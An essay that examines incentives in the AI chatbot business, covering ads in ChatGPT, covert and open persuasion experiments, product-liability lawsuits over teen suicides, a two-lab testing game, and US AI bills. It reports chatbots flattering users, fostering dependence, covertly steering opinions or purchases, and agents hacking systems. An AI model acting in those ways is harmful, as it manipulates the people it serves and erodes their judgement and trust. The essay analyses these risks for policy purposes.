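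By OpenAI's own description, ads appear beside the answers and do not change them. But that description covers how the two systems run, while Barcay's mechanism works through training. If OpenAI ever rewarded its models for something that rises with ad sales, such as the number of conversations that turn to shopping, the answers could change without any involvement from the ad system. Comparing the free plan with a paid one would not reveal this if both used the same model. It would help to know what companies optimise their models for, which is the information Barcay asks for in his essay.

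His concern about personal knowledge has partly come true. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to earlier ads. Advertisers see only totals, such as views and clicks, and users can turn personalisation off. Personal knowledge therefore already helps to sell things, but it affects which ads a user sees rather than how ChatGPT words its answers.

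OpenAI also has a reason to make its ads more effective. Days before it announced the $1 billion figure, advertising agencies were saying on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results from ChatGPT ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). One idea from the January announcement is to let users ask an ad questions before deciding whether to buy.

### Covert and open persuasion

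Researchers can measure how much a chatbot can influence people without their noticing, at least in politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

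Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot can quietly talk people into anything, but weaker evidence about shopping. The chatbot in the experiment argued against a view that people already held, while Barcay's job seeker has no firm opinion and is asking for one. Politics may come up only now and then, but people often ask for product advice just before they buy. An effect too small to matter to any one person can also be worth a lot to a seller. If 50 million people asked a chatbot which running shoes to buy, a shift of one percentage point would be 500,000 customers.

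Open persuasion, meanwhile, can get people to give money. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and found the AI nearly three times as effective at raising real donations for Save the Children. In their other experiments, the AI's advantage seemed to come from producing more information faster. Coached human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and length. A clearly labelled ad that answers questions would have the same advantage as the AI. Barcay may therefore be worrying most about the less effective method, hidden persuasion.

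People can decline to talk to an ad, and Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that assign people to conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy. Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power found in studies has not shown up in the real world.

Neither experiment measures the influence a company could have through agents that make purchases. If someone let an agent choose her running shoes, and training had biased it towards one retailer, the agent could buy there without the company having to persuade her.

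### Free access, paying customers and ad-free rivals

The main argument for advertising is that it funds access for people who cannot afford a subscription. OpenAI says that ads help to fund the infrastructure behind the free and Go plans, and that people on the free plan can turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages. This is a reasonable defence of labelled ads but not of hidden ones, because users cannot weigh a drawback they do not know about. Funding access this way also means that if ads do cause harm, it will fall mostly on the people who pay least.

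Another objection is that AI companies mostly do well by being useful. The code red supports this, because OpenAI put the quality of ChatGPT ahead of advertising and even ahead of Pulse, a personal assistant. That is hard to reconcile with Barcay's claim that the best answers do not win. OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions, business products and developer fees, and a business that pays for an assistant doesn't want it to steer staff towards another company's products. But the incentive to be useful is a poor safeguard when people ask for personal advice. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study thought the flattering responses were better, so subscribers might reward flattery too.

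Finally, a rival can refuse to carry ads, and Anthropic has run an advertising campaign to win users that way. This puts pressure on companies whose ads are visible or annoying, but much less on a company whose model has learned to steer people unnoticed, since its users would see no reason to leave. An essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking warns that more competition in AI could even make profiling and manipulation worse. A company without ads still gains from knowing its users better than its rivals do. Moure and colleagues propose weakening that advantage with open protocols that let other developers use the data, so that people could switch without starting from scratch.

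## Changing incentives instead of relying on voluntary ethics

OpenAI's promise that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers is an example of voluntary ethics, restraint that a company chooses and can later drop. Barcay does not expect such restraint to last when it costs money because, as he told Project Liberty, the market manages risk when harms "appear on balance sheets." A manager who wants to make a chatbot less habit-forming has to argue for giving up revenue. If users' dependence also cost the company money, the manager could argue for the change on financial grounds.

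OpenAI and Anthropic had both presented safety as central to their work, yet some events of 2026 at both companies support Barcay's case for changing incentives. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the complaints cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. The same week, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that it read like business interests winning out over safety concerns. The states have not yet proved their claims, and Hashim is only giving his reading of Anthropic's motives. Companies also sometimes hold back when no law forces them to, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

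The White House accord that six companies signed in September is also voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Auditors may well find faults, but a company that ignores those faults risks its reputation rather than a fine. In a September letter to the Senate, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) called for mandatory audits, arguing that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

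Barcay does not dismiss norms. He told Project Liberty that there is no single solution and that "awareness creates choice", and CHT works with documentary filmmakers to show people how AI products affect them. The Harvest Series episode has chapters titled "Policy and design solutions" and "Engineers and responsibility codes". A professional code could give an engineer grounds to refuse a dangerous task, but the company could assign it to someone else.

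### Product or service

The legal change Barcay and CHT emphasise most is product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product or a missing warning. It is unclear whether this law covers AI. If a chatbot is a service, someone it harms usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the provider failed to take reasonable care, whereas stricter rules can apply if it is a product. In a July briefing, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, says developers use this uncertainty to argue that state product laws do not apply to them.

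Two kinds of product liability claim matter most for chatbots. In a design defect claim, the company built the product as planned, but the design was unreasonably dangerous. A plaintiff might argue that a chatbot should have stopped a role-play and pointed a suicidal teenager to help. In a failure-to-warn claim, the company knew or should have known of a danger and did not warn users.

*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, explains that influential guidance for judges changed the test for design defects in 1998. Courts that follow the guidance weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, which makes product liability in these cases closer to negligence than to automatic liability.

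Product liability also suits Barcay's argument because his main worry is harm that nobody intended. Lawfare, a legal publication, points out that product liability focuses on defects in the product rather than on the developer's often opaque practices. A plaintiff therefore does not have to show that anyone meant to cause harm.

### The two labs with a legal cost

The earlier example of two labs shows what liability could do. Each lab gained by releasing its model early, whatever the other did, although both would have been better off if both had tested for longer. Suppose the law now adds an expected cost, L, to releasing early:

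L = chance of having to pay × damages

| | Lab B tests longer | Lab B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests longer** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 − L |
| **Lab A releases early** | A gets 4 − L, B gets 1 | A gets 2 − L, B gets 2 − L |

If Lab B tests, Lab A gets 3 by testing and 4 − L by releasing early. If Lab B releases early, Lab A gets 1 by testing and 2 − L by releasing early. Testing is better for Lab A in both cases when L is greater than 1. The same is true for Lab B, so neither lab has to trust the other to test.

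With damages of 10, a 5% chance of having to pay makes L equal to 0.5, which is too low to stop Lab A from releasing early. Against a lab that tests, it still gets 3.5 by releasing early and 3 by testing. A 20% chance makes L equal to 2, and both labs test. The threshold is a 10% chance, which makes L equal to 1. Lawmakers could raise L above 1 by increasing the damages or by making a careless company more likely to have to pay, for example by protecting employees who reveal what it knew.

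L has to be an *extra* cost of carelessness. If courts made careful and careless labs pay equally often, both choices would become more expensive and releasing early would still be better. Liability therefore changes the incentive only if judges and juries can tell careless labs from careful ones. *Product Liability and Safety* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026) describes how plaintiffs try to show carelessness. They obtain internal design discussions and test data, then tell the jury that the company "chose speed to market over safety". A message in which a manager cuts testing short to beat a rival could help plaintiffs win damages.

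There is some evidence that legal costs change what AI companies do. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* describes Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over copyrighted books as a sign that paying for licences is becoming safer than fighting in court. But copyright is an easier case because a court can check which books a company copied, and there is no similar record of the people whose judgement a chatbot has made worse.

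### Garcia and Raine

CHT has supported three prominent lawsuits over harm from chatbots, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had formed an intense emotional bond with a chatbot on Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* lists negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices among her claims, and says she blamed the chatbot's humanlike design and lack of safeguards.

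Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 the judge let the product liability claim go ahead. According to *AI as a Product*, an article on product liability law, she ruled that the app could count as a product and that the claim concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. This early ruling was important for CHT's approach, but it only allowed Garcia to try to prove a defect. It did not find that one existed, and other courts do not have to follow it.

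In January 2026, before any jury had decided the question, Character.AI and Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders, agreed in principle to settle several such lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The settlement costs the companies money but doesn't establish how much another company would have to pay for a similar design.

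In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in a California state court. Many more families and users have since sued. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law, a litigation group, had helped file a dozen complaints against OpenAI in the state's courts before adding four more in October 2026. The courts have combined many of these cases into one coordinated proceeding.

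The eight state attorneys general instead argue mainly that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were not. They cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to build dependence. This is close to Barcay's account of attachment, which a court could test against internal documents.

### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle by statute whether AI is a product. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. The bill, the US Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), covers the liability of developers, who make AI systems, and deployers, who put them to use. It also addresses unconscionable limits on liability, such as contract terms meant to waive a user's right to sue. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, people could bring claims in federal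 court, and the act would override state law only where the two conflict.

Barcay's organisation applauded the bill because it was simple, bipartisan and based on existing legal ideas. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

Other lawmakers have since proposed narrower rules. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy want developers and operators to face civil and criminal liability when AI agents hack into systems (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Support for liability comes from both parties but may not extend to most members of either party.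 Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and with the White House.

### CHT's roadmap

Product liability is only one part of what CHT wants. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap*, published in 2026, sets out seven principles:

1. Companies should build AI safely and transparently.
2. They owe the public a duty of care.
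3. AI design should centre on human well-being.
4. AI should not automate away meaningful work and human dignity.
5. Innovation should not come at the expense of rights and freedom.
6. Countries should agree on limits to AI.
7. Society should keep the power that AI brings in balance.

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) sorts its measures into norms, laws and product design. Camille Carlton and Pete Furlong of its policy staff explain them in the podcast episode *Here’s Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*. Furlong wants people to think of AI as a product and to hold its maker responsible rather than its user. He compares this to expecting carmakers to install seat belts. Such norms cost a company nothing by themselves, but they could influence the jurors and legislators who decide what it has to pay.

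The legal measures include safety testing before release, audits, certification and protection for whistleblowers. They would make it harder for companies to release systems early and riskier to hide faults. Furlong also suggests a tax system that favours spending on workers over replacing them, which would reduce the savings companies expect from automation.

Carlton objects to designing chatbots to speak in the first person, imitate human speech and always validate the user. She also opposes legal personhood for AI. She asks how anyone would collect damages or change a chatbot's behaviour if a victim had to sue the chatbot instead of its maker. A company that could shift responsibility to its chatbot would have an L close to zero.

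When asked what he would change first, Furlong chose clear lines of accountability. Carlton wanted both accountability and stronger rights for workers and users. Barcay's balance-sheet argument is closer to Furlong's answer.

### What has become law

Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits serious risks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) gives the main terms of the California and New York laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) covers the audits in Illinois.

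| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it would cost a company |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Mainly the work of publishing frameworks and reporting incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar work, with reports due within 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar work, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
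| AI LEAD Act | Proposal | Damages for people harmed by defective AI products |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Damages for unintended actions against third parties, and possibly a blocked release |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Delay or lost sales if the government does not approve a model |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Proposal | Possibly a blocked release, but no binding federal safety standards |

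The state laws mostly require disclosure. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even the smallest of them takes in more in a day than the maximum fine for a first violation. The Illinois audits will add a real expense, but a company will pay it whether or not its model hurts anyone. None of the three laws makes a developer compensate the people it harms.

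Disclosure can still strengthen liability. If a company publishes a safety framework and then ignores it, plaintiffs can compare its conduct with what it promised. In the two-lab example, this makes a careless lab more likely to have to pay.

The federal proposals go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the last three in the table. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would also let the government limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities, which deals with the race more directly than damages do.

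### Has the window closed?

Barcay said in October 2025 that business models would stay "malleable" for another 12 to 18 months. The shorter period ended in October 2026, and the longer one ends in April 2027. His claim is hard to test because he did not say how to tell when business models are no longer malleable. One reasonable sign is how much money a company would lose by changing its model.

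By that measure, there is now less opportunity to act. ChatGPT had no ads when Barcay spoke, so a ban on covert advertising would have taken no existing revenue from OpenAI. Ads now bring in revenue at a rate of at least $1 billion a year, and their sellers and buyers have a reason to defend them. The state laws will do little about this because they address the dangers of the most advanced models, not advertising or attachment.

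Congress is unlikely to act within Barcay's time frame. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those parts would begin in July 2028, more than a year after Barcay's later date.

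But change is still possible after a missed window. In the roadmap episode, Harris recalls that he and Raskin were already saying in 2013 that social media needed a trial like those of the tobacco companies. Such trials came 13 years later. This suggests that the law can still constrain an established business, but the delay supports Barcay's wish to act earlier. His deadline looks too precise, but he was right that revenue could grow faster than the law could adapt.

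### Objections to liability

Causation is often hard to prove. A suicide can have many causes, and MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* notes that opaque algorithms make it harder to assign responsibility. Chat logs help by preserving what the system said to a particular person, but they do not show what would have happened without it. Small harms spread over many people are even harder to litigate. If flattery makes millions of users slightly less willing to apologise, hardly any of them will notice an injury, let alone sue. Attorneys general can act for the public, but they too have to show that the company broke a law.

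Damages also cannot cover a catastrophe that exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a lab can pay at most 10 before it goes bankrupt, and an early release has a 1% chance of causing harm worth 1,000. The expected harm is 10, but the lab's expected payment is only 0.1, far below the threshold of 1. If the harm were extinction, no one would be left to collect damages. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes thorough documentation and independent audits, and argues that openness would reduce responsible developers' legal exposure. For the gravest dangers, rules that can stop a release are better than a larger penalty afterwards, and CHT recognises this in its call for testing before release.

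Liability could also keep useful products off the market. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* argues that the American system of injury lawsuits already stops many products and services from existing. A company that offers medical advice could have to pay when the advice hurts someone, but it does not collect the full value of the illnesses the advice prevents. It might therefore refuse to answer health questions even when answering would do more good than harm. The newer design-defect test reduces this risk because courts have to count a design's benefits, though a company still has to pay lawyers to argue for them.

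Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, adds that special rules for AI deter adoption and favour well-resourced companies over start-ups and nonprofits. He thinks general legal principles should apply instead. The Center for Humane Technology can partly agree, since its 2024 policy framework adapts existing product liability, according to its *Areas of Work*. But under a general right to sue, the cost of defending a lawsuit would still fall harder on small developers, a problem that New York's revenue threshold avoids.

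Fear of lawsuits could also make companies secretive. Engineers might avoid writing down a risk if a plaintiff could later read it to a jury. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) contrasts liability with immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure. Immunity might produce more openness, but companies would no longer have to pay for the harms they cause. Required testing and whistleblower protection seem to fit Barcay's argument better, because they make it harder for companies to avoid liability by not looking for risks.

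Daniel Castro makes the broadest case against restraint in *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, published by the Center for Data Innovation in September 2026. He argues that there is no empirical basis for estimating the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and that more capable AI could help researchers find vulnerabilities and test safeguards. A general slowdown might deprive them of useful tools. But Castro also says that fraud, cyberattacks and other measurable risks warrant serious investment in security, testing, monitoring and accountability. Barcay's argument is about why a company would make that investment when its rivals do not. Liability gives it a reason to do so without requiring anyone to accept an estimate of extinction risk. It would also delay some releases, since the labs in the example test for longer by releasing later.

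National rules also leave out rivals abroad. If Lab A faces an L of 2 and Lab B, in another country, faces none, Lab A tests and gets 1, while Lab B releases early and gets 4. Without the law, both would have released early and got 2 each. The problem is smaller for consumer chatbots, because a foreign company that sells to Americans can face American lawsuits too, even if collecting damages from it is harder. Carlton also doubts that most chatbots help the United States compete with China. But liability at home is not enough for a race to build the most powerful systems, so CHT's sixth principle calls for limits that countries agree on.
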